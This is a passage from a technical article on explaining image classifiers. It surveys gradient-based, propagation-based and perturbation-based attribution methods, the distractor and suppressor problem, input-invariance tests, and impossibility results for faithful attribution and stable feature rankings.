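where $M$ is the gradient map. The result shows how the score responds, on average, to each pixel in the neighbourhood of the image. SmoothGrad needs no baseline image, but the user has to choose the noise level $\sigma$. Smilkov and colleagues got the best-looking maps when $\sigma$ was 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little change beyond 50 copies. They judged the maps by eye, because nobody knew what the correct map was.

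*Local Additive Feature Attribution* explains that this average is the exact gradient of a smoothed network, whose score for an image is the original network's average score over noisy copies of it. The map therefore describes a slightly different network from the one that classified the image. SmoothGrad can also introduce noise, because some copies contain impossible pixel values, such as values darker than black. *AdaptGrad* (2024) puts the share of this added noise at up to 12.6%.

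### Integrated Gradients

Neither method solves the problem of saturation. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate it with the function $f(x) = 1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the derivative is zero, so gradient times input is zero too, although the input has raised the output from 0 to 1. Their method, Integrated Gradients, averages the derivatives along a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the image $x$:

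$$\phi_i = (x_i-x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

In the example, the derivative is 1 on the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the correct contribution of 1. For a photograph with a black baseline, the method fades the picture in from black, usually in 20 to 300 steps, and averages each pixel's derivative over those steps.

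The attributions add up to $S(x)-S(x')$, a property known as completeness. Users can check the total, and if it is clearly off, they need more steps. Two networks that give the same output for every input also get the same map, which Sundararajan and colleagues call implementation invariance. They show that some other methods, including layer-wise relevance propagation, violate it.

Integrated Gradients attributes the difference between an image's score and a baseline's score to individual pixels, so the result depends on the choice of baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* gives the example of a score $x_1x_2$ at the input $(1,1)$. With the baseline $(0,0)$, each feature gets ½. With the baseline $(1,0)$, the first gets 0 and the second gets 1, because only the second differs from the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero and no signal,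 such as a black image. But *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) warns that a constant baseline tends to overrate features far from its value and underrate those close to it. With a black baseline, a crow's black feathers would get little credit even if the network relied on them heavily.

### Guided backpropagation, relevance propagation and Grad-CAM

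Guided backpropagation changes the rule for passing a gradient back through a ReLU unit. With $a_i$ as the unit's activation and $R_i^{(l+1)}$ as the gradient arriving from above,

$$R_i^{(l)} = \begin{cases} R_i^{(l+1)} & \text{if } a_i > 0 \text{ and } R_i^{(l+1)} > 0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Rectified Gradient with a threshold of zero applies the same rule as guided backpropagation. The rule is meant to show which pattern in the image activated the units that support the class, and it needs no baseline. Because it discards negative gradients, it also discards evidence against the class. The maps are crisp, but when Smilkov and colleagues compared maps for two objects in the same picture, guided backpropagation seemed to distinguish the objects least well.

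Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the class score and divides it among the units of each earlier layer until it reaches the pixels. In the basic version, known as the z-rule, unit $j$ passes its relevance $R_j$ to its inputs in proportion to what each contributed to it:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj}}\,R_j .$$

Total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, apart from what the biases absorb. Suppose one input contributes 6 to a unit and another contributes −2, so the unit's activation and relevance are both 4. The z-rule assigns 6 and −2 to the inputs. Other versions treat positive and negative contributions separately. In the αβ-rule, as *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes it, the positive contributions share $\alpha$ times the relevance and the negative ones share $-\beta$ times it, where $\alpha-\beta=1$. With $\alpha=1$ the two inputs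 get 4 and 0, and with $\alpha=2$ they get 8 and −4. All three results add up to 4, so completeness does not determine how to divide the score.

The z-rule uses zero as its reference in every layer. In *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors*, Kindermans, Müller and colleagues (2016) proved that the rule produces the same map as gradient times input in networks with only ReLU and max pooling, if the biases count as inputs. The maps match because each denominator in the formula equals the activation of unit $j$, which cancels against the same factor in $R_j$. This leaves only a product of weights along the active paths, which is the gradient.

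Grad-CAM stops at the last convolutional layer instead of continuing to the pixels. It weights each feature map $A^k$ by the average derivative of the score over the map's $Z$ positions:

$$L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{p}\frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_p}.$$

The result is a coarse grid, enlarged to the size of the picture, that shows where the features that favour the class are active. Grad-CAM needs no baseline, but its values do not add up to the score. The averaging can also hide relevant regions. Suppose a feature is equally active on the left and right, and raises the score on the left as much as it lowers it on the right. Its average derivative is then zero, so Grad-CAM shows it in neither place. The HiResCAM variant avoids this by multiplying activations and derivatives position by position.

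### Occlusion, LIME and SHAP

Perturbation methods change parts of the image and record what happens to the score, so they do not need access to the network's weights. In occlusion, which Zeiler and Fergus introduced for CNNs, the attribution of a patch $P$ is

$$\phi_P = S(x) - S(x_{\setminus P}),$$

where $x_{\setminus P}$ is the image with a fixed colour in place of the patch. This directly measures how much the score falls when that colour covers the patch. The chosen colour is the reference. Occlusion can miss redundant features, though. If either a bird's head or its tail is enough for the full score, covering just one of them changes nothing.

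LIME hides many random combinations of image segments and fits a simple model $g$ to the resulting scores:

$$\min_g \sum_z \pi(z)\,\big(S(x_z)-g(z)\big)^2 + \Omega(g).$$

Here $z$ lists which segments are visible, $x_z$ is the masked image, $\pi(z)$ gives more weight to images similar to the original, and $\Omega$ penalises complicated models. The model $g$ is usually linear, and its coefficients are the attributions. They show which segments matter in the best simple approximation to the network near this image. The user must choose the segments, what replaces the hidden ones, and how quickly the weights fall as similarity to the original decreases.

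SHAP uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and were meant for dividing a payoff among players. For $d$ features, the attribution of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|T|!\,(d-|T|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T)\big],$$

where $N$ is the set of all features and $v(T)$ is the score when only the features in $T$ are present. In words, SHAP adds the features one at a time, records how much feature $i$ changes the score when its turn comes, and averages over all possible orders. Absent features take values from a reference image or data set. Fifty segments have about $10^{15}$ combinations, so in practice the software samples them. One version, KernelSHAP, recovers the same values with a regression like LIME's, using a particular choice of $\pi$.

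Two well-founded methods can disagree even when they use the same baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at the input $(1,3)$ with a baseline of zeros. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$ because it is the smaller value along the whole line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values give each feature half the credit because raising either one alone from zero doesn't change the output. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. Methods often disagree in practice too. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

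Attribution methods can agree and still be wrong. For a linear model whose input contains a distractor, most of them give the same result, which does not show where the signal is.

### Two inputs and one distractor

In *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks*, Kindermans and colleagues consider data with two inputs,

$$x = y\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} + e\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

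The model should predict $y$, and $e$ is a distractor that varies independently of it. For example, the first input might be the brightness of a pixel on a bird, and the second the brightness of a pixel on a leaf beside it. Then $y$ is a property of the plumage and $e$ is the strength of the light on both, so the second input contains no signal.

A linear model with weights $w = (1,-1)$ predicts $y$ perfectly, because subtracting the second input from the first removes $e$. If $y=0.5$ and $e=2$, the input is $(2.5, 2)$ and the output is 0.5. The table shows the attributions from the methods that apply to this model. It omits Grad-CAM, which requires a convolutional layer.

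| | First input | Second input |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation | 1 | −1 |
| Gradient times input, LRP with the z-rule | 2.5 | −2 |
| Integrated Gradients, occlusion, SHAP, and LIME without a penalty, all with zero as the reference | 2.5 | −2 |
| Contribution of the signal alone | 0.5 | 0 |

SmoothGrad can't improve on the gradient here, because a linear model has the same gradient everywhere and averaging does not change it. The attributions of 2.5 and −2 correctly add up to 0.5, but the signal contributes only $(0.5, 0)$ to them, while the distractor, the light, contributes $(2,-2)$. The two parts of the distractor cancel when the model adds up its inputs but remain in a map that shows each input separately. Kindermans and colleagues conclude that this is why LRP maps with the z-rule look noisy.

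Kindermans, Müller and colleagues illustrated the same weakness in an earlier paper by training a small, fully connected network on handwritten digits with different amounts of random noise. Without noise, the z-rule gave very crisp maps, partly because the black background had a value of zero. Its maps got worse as the noise increased. Plain gradient maps had a noisy background at every noise level but stayed fairly stable. They compared the maps by eye and tested only this one network.

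The weights in the linear example must respond to the signal with the right strength, so $w\cdot(1,0)=1$, and cancel the distractor, so $w\cdot(1,1)=0$. The second condition fixes the direction of the weights, and the first only sets their length and sign. If the light affected the leaf twice as much as the bird, the distractor's direction would be $(1,2)$ and the weights would become $(1,-0.5)$, although the signal had not changed.

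Conversely, the signal can change while the weights stay the same. Suppose the signal were entirely in the second input, with direction $(0,-1)$, and the distractor were still $(1,1)$. The weights $(1,-1)$ would again be correct, and the input $(2.5, 2)$ would again give an output of 0.5, this time with $e=2.5$. The model, input vector and output are the same in both cases, but the signal is in a different component of the input. A method that uses only those three must produce the same map for both cases, so it cannot locate the signal correctly in both.

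A negative attribution does not by itself show what kind of information a region contains. Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a network that grades eye disease from photographs of the retina. The map was positive around the edges of lesions and negative inside them, so they concluded that the network focuses on the boundary. They may be right, but a network that subtracts one region's brightness from another's to correct for lighting could produce a similar map.

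### From weights to activation patterns

Neuroscientists have the same problem when they train linear classifiers on brain recordings. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) warn that a surgeon who relied on such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue. They distinguish a filter, the set of weights that extracts a signal from the data, from an activation pattern, which describes how strongly, and with which sign, the signal appears in each input. In the two-input example, the filter is $(1,-1)$ and the pattern is $(1,0)$.

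In one example, two classes differ only in the first of two channels, but the noise in the two channels is correlated. The best linear classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first. This raises the correlation between the classifier's output and the class label from 0.83, for the first channel alone, to 0.92. Someone reading the weights would conclude that the second channel is more important, even though it contains no information about the class.

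To convert filters into patterns, Haufe and colleagues look for the reverse model, which describes the data in terms of the outputs. Let $W$ hold one column of weights per output, so that the outputs are $\hat s = W^\top x$, and shift all variables to have a mean of zero. The reverse model is $x = A\hat s + \varepsilon$, where the remainder $\varepsilon$ must be uncorrelated with the outputs. Multiplying both sides by $\hat s^\top$ and averaging over the data gives $\Sigma_x W = A\,\Sigma_{\hat s}$, and therefore

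$$A = \Sigma_x W\,\Sigma_{\hat s}^{-1},$$

where $\Sigma_x$ and $\Sigma_{\hat s}$ are the covariance matrices of the inputs and outputs. For a single output $\hat y$, the pattern is simply the covariance of each input with the output, divided by the output's variance:

$$a = \frac{\Sigma_x w}{\sigma_{\hat y}^2} = \frac{\mathrm{cov}[x,\hat y]}{\sigma_{\hat y}^2}.$$

Suppose that in the two-input example $y$ has a variance of 0.25 and $e$ has a variance of 4. Then

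$$\Sigma_x w = \begin{pmatrix}4.25 & 4\\ 4 & 4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.25\\0\end{pmatrix},$$

and dividing by the output's variance of 0.25 gives $(1,0)$, the correct pattern. The conversion works because it uses information that the weights lack, namely how the inputs vary together in the data.

Filters and patterns are guaranteed to point in the same direction only if the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly correlated, so weights on pixels will generally be misleading. The distinction also matters when deleting a concept from a network's activations. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) shows that deleting the pattern direction removes all linear information about the concept, while deleting the filter direction leaves some behind. In the two-input example,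 removing everything along $(1,0)$ leaves $(0,e)$, which contains nothing about $y$. Removing everything along $(1,-1)$ leaves $e+y/2$ in both inputs, which another model could still use to estimate $y$.

The conversion can't correct a bad model. Haufe and colleagues note that the quality of a pattern depends on how well the model extracts the signal, and *Decoding dynamic brain patterns from evoked responses* (2016) advises caution when a classifier performs poorly. A pattern also doesn't show which inputs affect the model's output. The leaf has a pattern value of zero, but if its brightness were set to zero, the model would output 2.5 instead of 0.5. Researchers disagree about whether to call a suppressor like the leaf important.

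### PatternNet and PatternAttribution

Although a CNN is not linear, each of its neurons computes a weighted sum followed by a ReLU, so Kindermans and colleagues estimate a pattern for every neuron. They split the neuron's input $x$ into a signal $s$, which varies with the neuron's output $y = w^\top x$, and a distractor $d$, which contributes nothing to $y$. These conditions are not enough to identify the signal, because the estimate $\hat s = u\,y/(w^\top u)$ produces the right output for almost any direction $u$.

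To choose between estimates, Kindermans and colleagues check what is left after subtracting the estimated signal from the input. If the estimate is good, nothing in the remainder should help to predict the output. Their quality measure is

$$\rho = 1 - \max_v \,\mathrm{corr}\big(w^\top x,\; v^\top(x-\hat s)\big),$$

where $v$ is the set of weights that best reconstructs the output from the remainder. In the two-input example, the correct pattern leaves $(e,e)$, which is uncorrelated with $y$, so $\rho=1$. If we use the weights as the signal direction instead, the remainder is $e+y/2$ in both inputs. With the variances above, its correlation with $y$ is 0.12, and $\rho$ is 0.88. The wrong direction still scores fairly well because the strong distractor hides most of the signal that was left behind. The measure also doesn't penalise an estimate for including too much. An estimate that counted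 the entire input as signal would leave no remainder to reconstruct anything from.

If the signal depends linearly on the output, the best estimate is $\hat s = a\,y$ with $a = \mathrm{cov}[x,y]/\sigma_y^2$, which is the activation pattern of Haufe and colleagues. For a neuron followed by a ReLU, Kindermans and colleagues refine this. The ReLU sets negative outputs to zero, so the neuron only has to cancel distractors in inputs that give a positive output. They therefore compute a separate pattern for those inputs,

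$$a_+ = \frac{E_+[xy]-E_+[x]\,E[y]}{w^\top E_+[xy]-w^\top E_+[x]\,E[y]},$$

where $E_+$ is the average over inputs with a positive output and $E$ is the average over all inputs. A similar formula gives the pattern for negative outputs.

PatternNet and PatternAttribution both work like ordinary backpropagation but replace the weights with other values. PatternNet uses the pattern $a_+$ to estimate the signal, which it shows as a colour image. PatternAttribution uses $w\odot a_+$, the product of each weight and the matching pattern entry, to produce a heat map of the signal's contributions. In the two-input example, PatternAttribution assigns $(1\times1,\,-1\times0)\times0.5 = (0.5,0)$, which is correct.

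PatternAttribution can also be seen as LRP with a better reference. It replaces LRP's zero reference for each neuron with $x_0 = x - a\,w^\top x$, the input minus its estimated signal. In the example this is $(2,2)$, the same lighting without the signal. Integrated Gradients with the baseline $(2,2)$ would also give $(0.5,0)$. However, someone must first know or estimate the distractor, which differs from one image to the next.

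### Tests on VGG-16

Kindermans and colleagues tested the patterns on a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet. They estimated the patterns from half of the training images, used the other half to find the best $v$ for each neuron, and computed $\rho$ on 50,000 new images. Estimating the patterns took three to four hours on four GPUs. Each explanation then needed only one backward pass.

The weights captured some of the signal in the first layer but did little better than random directions in higher layers. The learned patterns did much better in every layer. This suggests that distractors largely determine the weights in a real CNN, as they do in the linear example. The linear and two-part patterns performed about equally well in the convolutional layers, but the two-part pattern was best in the fully connected layers.

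The second test evaluated heat maps for the whole network. Kindermans and colleagues divided each image into nine-by-nine-pixel patches and ranked them by total attribution. They replaced each patch with its average colour, starting with the highest-ranked, and recorded how fast the predicted probability of the original class fell. PatternAttribution with the two-part pattern produced by far the fastest drop. The z-rule, which treats the whole input as signal, came second.

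The linear pattern did worse than both the z-rule and the weights, and beat only a random order of patches, even though it had captured much more of the signal than the weights when neurons were tested one at a time. A good $\rho$ for individual neurons is therefore not enough for a good map of the whole network. One possible reason is that the method treats each neuron separately, so small errors can build up over 16 layers. Sundararajan and colleagues had also pointed out that in tests of this kind, the score may fall only because altered images can look unlike anything in the training data.

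### Shifting the input

In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) found another way attributions can depend on something irrelevant to the decision. Suppose we add a constant vector $m$ to every image, both in training and in use. A network can compensate by changing its first-layer biases from $b$ to $b-w^\top m$, which leaves its weights, gradients and predictions the same. Kindermans and colleagues argue that attributions should also stay the same, a requirement they call input invariance.

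The two-input model shows how this can fail. If we subtract 2.5 from both inputs, $(2.5,2)$ becomes $(0,-0.5)$. The output is still 0.5, and here the bias also stays the same because the weights cancel the shift. But gradient times input changes from $(2.5,-2)$ to $(0,0.5)$, so all the credit now goes to the input that contains no signal.

The experiment used a fully connected network trained on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, and a second network that made identical predictions on shifted versions of the images. The first shift subtracted 1 from every pixel. The second added a checkerboard, and the third added a faint drawing of a cat, calculated so that the cat would appear in the gradient-times-input map. The table shows whether each method's map changed.

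| | Subtracting 1 | Checkerboard | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | changed | changed | changed |
| LRP with the z-rule | changed | changed | changed |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | changed | changed | changed |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | same | changed | changed |
| PatternAttribution | same | same | same |

With the third shift, all the methods except PatternAttribution showed a cat as part of the explanation for a digit. PatternAttribution passed because adding a constant does not change the covariances it uses. SmoothGrad passed or failed along with the method it averaged.

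Defenders of Integrated Gradients can reply that the baseline should be transformed along with the data. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) gives the example of converting a model from Fahrenheit to Celsius, which doesn't change the attributions as long as the input and baseline still represent the same temperatures. *Explainable Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2024) shows this for a model of house prices near Taipei, where rescaling the inputs and the baseline together left every attribution unchanged.

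This explains the failures in the table. Subtracting 1 from every pixel makes zero stand for white instead of black, so the two maps with a zero baseline compare the digit with different pictures. Adding the checkerboard turns the original black image into the checkerboard itself, so using the checkerboard as the baseline would restore the original map. The experiment therefore shows that a map is hard to interpret unless the reader knows the baseline and how the software prepared the images, not that Integrated Gradients is inconsistent. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues agree that normalising the data would undo these particular shifts, but they see no general rule for choosing a baseline. They add that people would notice a cat in the explanation of a digit, but might not notice a similar distortion in the explanation of a model for sound or text.

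Input invariance is also not enough to show that a method is good. Plain gradients passed the first test, and no constant shift can change them, because the compensating network has the same weights as the original. Yet in the two-input example, the gradient assigns as much importance to the leaf as to the bird.

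## What attribution provably cannot tell, and the dispute over what "important" means

When one attribution method fails, a better one might still succeed, but *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves limits for a whole class of methods, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. The limits concern whether someone who sees only the attributions can tell how the model would respond if a feature changed. For example, a hospital might want to know whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis.

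### Same attribution, opposite behaviour

The theorems cover every method that is both complete and linear. As with Integrated Gradients, completeness means that the attributions $\phi_j$ add up to the change in output from the baseline, which here can be a single image or a whole distribution $\mu$ of inputs:

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}\,f(X).$$

An attribution method is linear if, when the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, $f(x)=\sum_j f_j(x_j)$, it gives feature $j$ the same attribution as it would if $f_j$ were the entire model. The functions $f_j$ themselves can be nonlinear.

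If a model has only one feature and a single baseline point, completeness fixes the attribution at $f(x)-f(x')$, whatever the method. For example, the feature could be the brightness of one pixel, which is 1 in the picture and 0 in the black baseline. Model A outputs the brightness itself. Model B outputs 1.5 times the brightness when the brightness is at most 0.8, and 2 minus the brightness above that. Model C's output falls from 1 to 0.8 as the brightness rises from 0 to 0.8, and then equals the brightness.

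| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Attribution | Output if the pixel gets slightly brighter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | rises |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | falls |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | rises |

A and B have the same attribution but respond in opposite ways to a small change. A and C are identical for every brightness above 0.8, but one has an attribution of 1 and the other 0. So a positive attribution does not mean that increasing the feature raises the output, and a zero attribution does not mean that the feature has no effect.

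All three models are tiny ReLU networks. Model B, for instance, is $1.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-2.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.8)$. The same construction works for one pixel among thousands because, by linearity, adding functions of other pixels leaves this pixel's attribution unchanged. Bilodeau and colleagues prove more generally that, for any behaviour near the input and any number, there is a model with that behaviour whose attribution equals that number. They construct it by changing the function outside the neighbourhood until the baseline average gives the chosen attribution.

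Suppose someone uses attributions to decide whether the output rises or falls. Models A and B produce the same attribution, so any rule based on it answers "falls" with the same probability $h$ for both. The rule is right about A, whose output rises, with probability $1-h$, and right about B, whose output falls, with probability $h$. These probabilities add up to 1, as they would for a coin flip. In medical testing terms, the specificity is at most one minus the sensitivity.

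### What the theorem assumes

The proof needs two assumptions. First, part of the baseline must lie outside the neighbourhood, which holds for a black baseline unless the pixel is already nearly black. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine the behaviour in question with straight-line pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition, but linear models don't, and for them most attribution methods do recover how the output responds.

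The theorem concerns the worst case over all networks an architecture can represent, and training might never produce a pair like A and B. Bilodeau and colleagues address this by studying the very simple models $ax^n-x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution. They prove that, with a suitable baseline centred on zero, the sign of the attribution at $x=1$ differs from the sign of the slope more than a quarter of the time.

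They also trained ten CNNs on each of three data sets (handwritten digits, small pictures of clothing, and CIFAR-10). They changed single pixels by up to 10% of their range and checked whether the attributions predicted the direction and size of the effect. Integrated Gradients, SHAP, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME were all close to random guessing. The theorem does not cover the last three, so it can't fully explain the result. Single pixels are also a hard test, since most people look at regions of an attribution map rather than individual pixels. The theorem extends to groups of pixels, but the experiment did not test them.

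Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the plain gradient is always right for small enough changes. For larger ones, they recommend defining the task precisely and measuring the answer on the model itself. Finding out what happens if plain background replaces the watermark takes only one more run of the network. Broader questions take more runs. Testing whether changes of up to 5% to a ten-pixel watermark can move the output by more than 1% takes about 20,000 runs, which detect such an effect with over 90% probability and no false alarms. This guarantee requires a known limit on how fast the output can change, because otherwise the output could spike between tested values. The number of runs also grows exponentially with the number of pixels that change together, so the approach cannot replace an attribution map when nobody yet has a specific suspicion.

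### Equally good models, different explanations

A correct explanation of one network may not hold for another that is just as accurate. Panos, Kleint and Zbinden (2023), in *Identifying preflare spectral features using explainable artificial intelligence*, trained CNNs to recognise from the spectrum of a solar active region whether a large flare was less than 25 minutes away. In a check on artificial spectra, two separately trained networks both classified almost perfectly, but their Grad-CAM maps differed. The maps covered an artefact in the middle of the spectrum unevenly and gave some weight to the cores of the spectral lines, which were unimportant. The maps alone cannot show whether the two networks relied on different parts of the artefact or Grad-CAM was imprecise.

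Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that some disagreement of this kind is unavoidable. If features are collinear, meaning strongly correlated, and equally good models order them differently, no ranking of the features by importance can be faithful, stable and complete. A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the model's attribution for the first is higher. It is stable if it is the same for all the models under consideration, and complete if it decides the order of every pair of features. This sense of "complete" is unrelated to attributions adding up to the output.

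Suppose that two neighbouring pixels on a bird's breast always have the same brightness. One model gives the left pixel a weight of 0.9 and the right pixel 0.1, and a second model has these weights reversed. Their predictions are identical on every such picture. A complete ranking must put one of the pixels first. If it is the left pixel and the ranking is stable, the left pixel also comes first for the second model, whose attribution is higher for the right pixel, so the ranking is not faithful to that model. If it is the right pixel, a stable ranking is not faithful to the first model.

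The argument requires only a pair of models that order two features in opposite ways. Caraker and colleagues call this the Rashomon property, after the film in which witnesses contradict one another. They checked the proof in Lean, a program that verifies each logical step, and it uses no other axioms about how models or training work.

Their numerical results need more assumptions. The full set of 305 computer-checked theorems rests on 16 axioms, some of which describe how gradient-boosted decision trees, a common model for tabular data, divide their splits among correlated features. The Lean proof checker verifies that the results follow from the axioms, but not that real models obey them. At a correlation of 0.9, the idealised formula predicts that the dominant feature gets 5.3 times as many splits as a correlated one. In experiments the ratio was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree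 depth.

Correlated features can still have a stable ranking if their importance clearly differs. In a table of tumour measurements, two features with a correlation of 0.98 swapped places in 48% of comparisons between separately trained tree models, close to the 50% expected by chance. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, swapped in only 2%. Fully connected neural networks gave less stable rankings than trees on these data. With the networks, 87% of feature pairs swapped places in more than 10% of comparisons, compared with 37% for trees.

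Caraker and colleagues suggest averaging the attributions of many models and reporting a tie when two features cannot be separated, which gives up completeness. They recommend at least 25 models, but for the most unstable tumour pair, averages of 25 models still swapped the order 30% of the time. The rate was zero for averages of 50, but the study had only 50 models for this test, so each average may have used all of them.

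### From tables to pixels

Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, and the core proof applies to them wherever two equally good networks rank them differently. It also applies to an attribution map of a single image, because it does not depend on where the scores come from. It does not show how often real CNNs disagree in this way.

For tabular data, Caraker and colleagues argue that disagreement is inevitable if two features play symmetrical roles in the data and swapping them turns any model into another possible model. They count neural networks among the models that allow this, since one can swap the weights attached to two inputs. That is true of a fully connected network, but a convolutional layer applies the same filter everywhere, so in general no change of weights can make up for swapping two neighbouring pixels. They also tested image data only with tree models, so those tests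 provide little evidence about CNNs. In the one image data set for which they give separate results, 64-pixel pictures of digits, 572 of 2,016 pixel pairs were unstable.

*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) provides more direct evidence by comparing attribution maps among models of nearly equal accuracy. It computes the maps with gradients, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and LRP, and measures agreement partly by the overlap between each pair's highest-ranked features. Varying only the random starting weights produced fewer models that met the accuracy threshold, but their maps often differed markedly. This effect was weaker on image data, perhaps because CNNs learn partly the same features in each run. Relaxing the accuracy threshold let in many more models but hardly changed how much the maps agreed.

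How much this matters depends on what the map is for. An engineer debugging a particular network needs a map faithful to that network, even if retraining would change the map. A scientist who wants to learn about solar flares should not trust a feature that maps highlight for only one of several equally good networks.

### Why single scores cannot express interactions

So far, every feature has received a single number. That is not enough when the effect of one feature depends on another. The simplest case is XOR, a function that is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise:

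$$f(x_1,x_2) = x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2 .$$

For example, a class might contain birds with either pale wings or a pale tail, but not both. For a bird with both, the input is $(1,1)$ and the output is 0. With the baseline $(0,0)$, SHAP adds the features one at a time. The first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the second lowers it back to 0. Averaged over the two orders, each feature gets $(1-1)/2=0$. Integrated Gradients also gives both features zero. A model that ignored its input would have the same map, even though changing either feature alone would flip the bird classifier's decision.

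One solution is to give scores to sets of features. The Harsanyi dividend, which comes from game theory, is the part of the output that a set $T$ adds beyond what its smaller subsets already account for:

$$d(T)=\sum_{S\subseteq T}(-1)^{|T|-|S|}\,v(S),$$

where $v(S)$ is the output when only the features in $S$ are present. In the XOR example, each feature alone has a dividend of 1, and the pair has $0-1-1+0=-2$. These three numbers describe the function fully. The Shapley value divides the −2 equally between the two features, which is how the interaction disappears.

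Each additional feature doubles the number of sets, so nobody can compute all the dividends for a photograph. In *H-Sets*, Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues (2026) search for a few important sets instead. They start from the pixel with the highest Integrated Gradients score in a region outlined by a separate segmentation model. They then add pixels for which the second derivative $\partial^2 f/\partial x_i\partial x_j$ exceeds a threshold. This derivative is zero if the two pixels contribute independently. It is also zero almost everywhere in a ReLU network, so they replace ReLU with a smooth approximation for this step. The default on ImageNet is five sets of up to 2,000 features each.

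To test the maps, Mehrotra and colleagues replaced the highest-ranked pixels with values estimated from their surroundings and measured how much accuracy fell. On ImageNet with VGG-16, H-Sets scored 0.34 (higher is better), compared with 0.32 for the best rival interaction method and 0.13 for Integrated Gradients. H-Sets took about 24 seconds to explain each image, and Integrated Gradients took 0.13 seconds. Part of H-Sets' advantage came from its choice of starting pixels. With random starting pixels, its score dropped to 0.30 on VGG-16 and from 0.26 to 0.17 on a ResNet, where Integrated Gradients scored 0.23.

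H-Sets would still have trouble with XOR. The second derivative of the function above is −2, and the published rule accepts only values above a positive threshold, so it would miss the pair. H-Sets also chooses its starting pixel with a method that gives both features zero. Its formula for scoring a set adds up the absolute effects of sampled subsets, without the alternating signs of the Harsanyi dividend, so a set can score highly even if its pixels do not interact. H-Sets produces compact maps of regions that affect the network's output, but it does not separate interactions from individual effects as cleanly as the theory behind it does.

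### Is a suppressor important?

Even with a perfect method, researchers would disagree about what it should highlight. The clearest case is the suppressor, such as a leaf whose brightness lets a network correct for the light on a bird. Haufe and colleagues hold that a feature $x_j$ may count as important only if it is statistically associated with the target $y$:

$$x_j \text{ is important} \;\Rightarrow\; x_j \not\perp y .$$

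This condition is necessary but not sufficient, because a feature that is linked to the target can still be unimportant if the model ignores it.

Their strongest argument is that people do draw this conclusion from a map. A doctor takes a highlighted region as evidence of disease, and may reject a good model if they know the region is unrelated to the disease. A scientist may propose the highlighted variable as a new risk factor. If the highlighted feature is a suppressor, both are misled. Common tests of faithfulness do not catch the error. Removing a suppressor makes the model less accurate, so a map that highlights one passes.

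The opposing view is that an explanation should include whatever the model's output depends on. Sundararajan and colleagues built a version of this into Integrated Gradients, which must give a feature a non-zero attribution if an image and its baseline differ only in that feature and produce different outputs. The best argument for this view is that suppressors can cause failures. Suppose a photographer uses a flash that lights the bird but not the leaf behind it. The network still corrects for the light on the leaf, so it gets the bird's plumage wrong, and an explanation that left out the leaf would hide the cause.

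One side can say that the model "uses" the leaf and the other that it does not, because they have different changes in mind. If the sun comes out, the bird and the leaf both get brighter, and a model that cancels the light perfectly gives the same output. If someone edits only the leaf pixels, the output changes. Haufe and colleagues are concerned with the first kind of change, which happens in the world, while most attribution methods measure something closer to the second.

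XOR is a problem for the statistical condition. If pale wings and pale tails each occur half the time, independently of each other, neither feature alone is associated with the class, so the condition would rule out both, even though together they determine the class. Yet Haufe and colleagues list discovering diseases that depend on an interaction between several genes as one purpose of explanations.

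Allowing features that are informative only in combination would solve this, but it would admit suppressors again. Suppose the target is whether a bird is pale, and half the pictures are photographic negatives. Let $x_1$ be whether the bird looks pale in the picture and $x_2$ whether the picture is a negative. The bird is pale if exactly one of these is true, so the data are identical to those for wings and tails. But here $x_2$ is unrelated to the bird and only corrects $x_1$. No rule based on statistical association alone can treat the two cases differently. This supports Haufe and colleagues' broader claim that a feature's role depends on how the data were generated, but also shows that their condition is too strict for interactions.

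Neither definition suits every purpose, as the table shows.

| Question | What should count as important | Include suppressors? |
|---|---|---|
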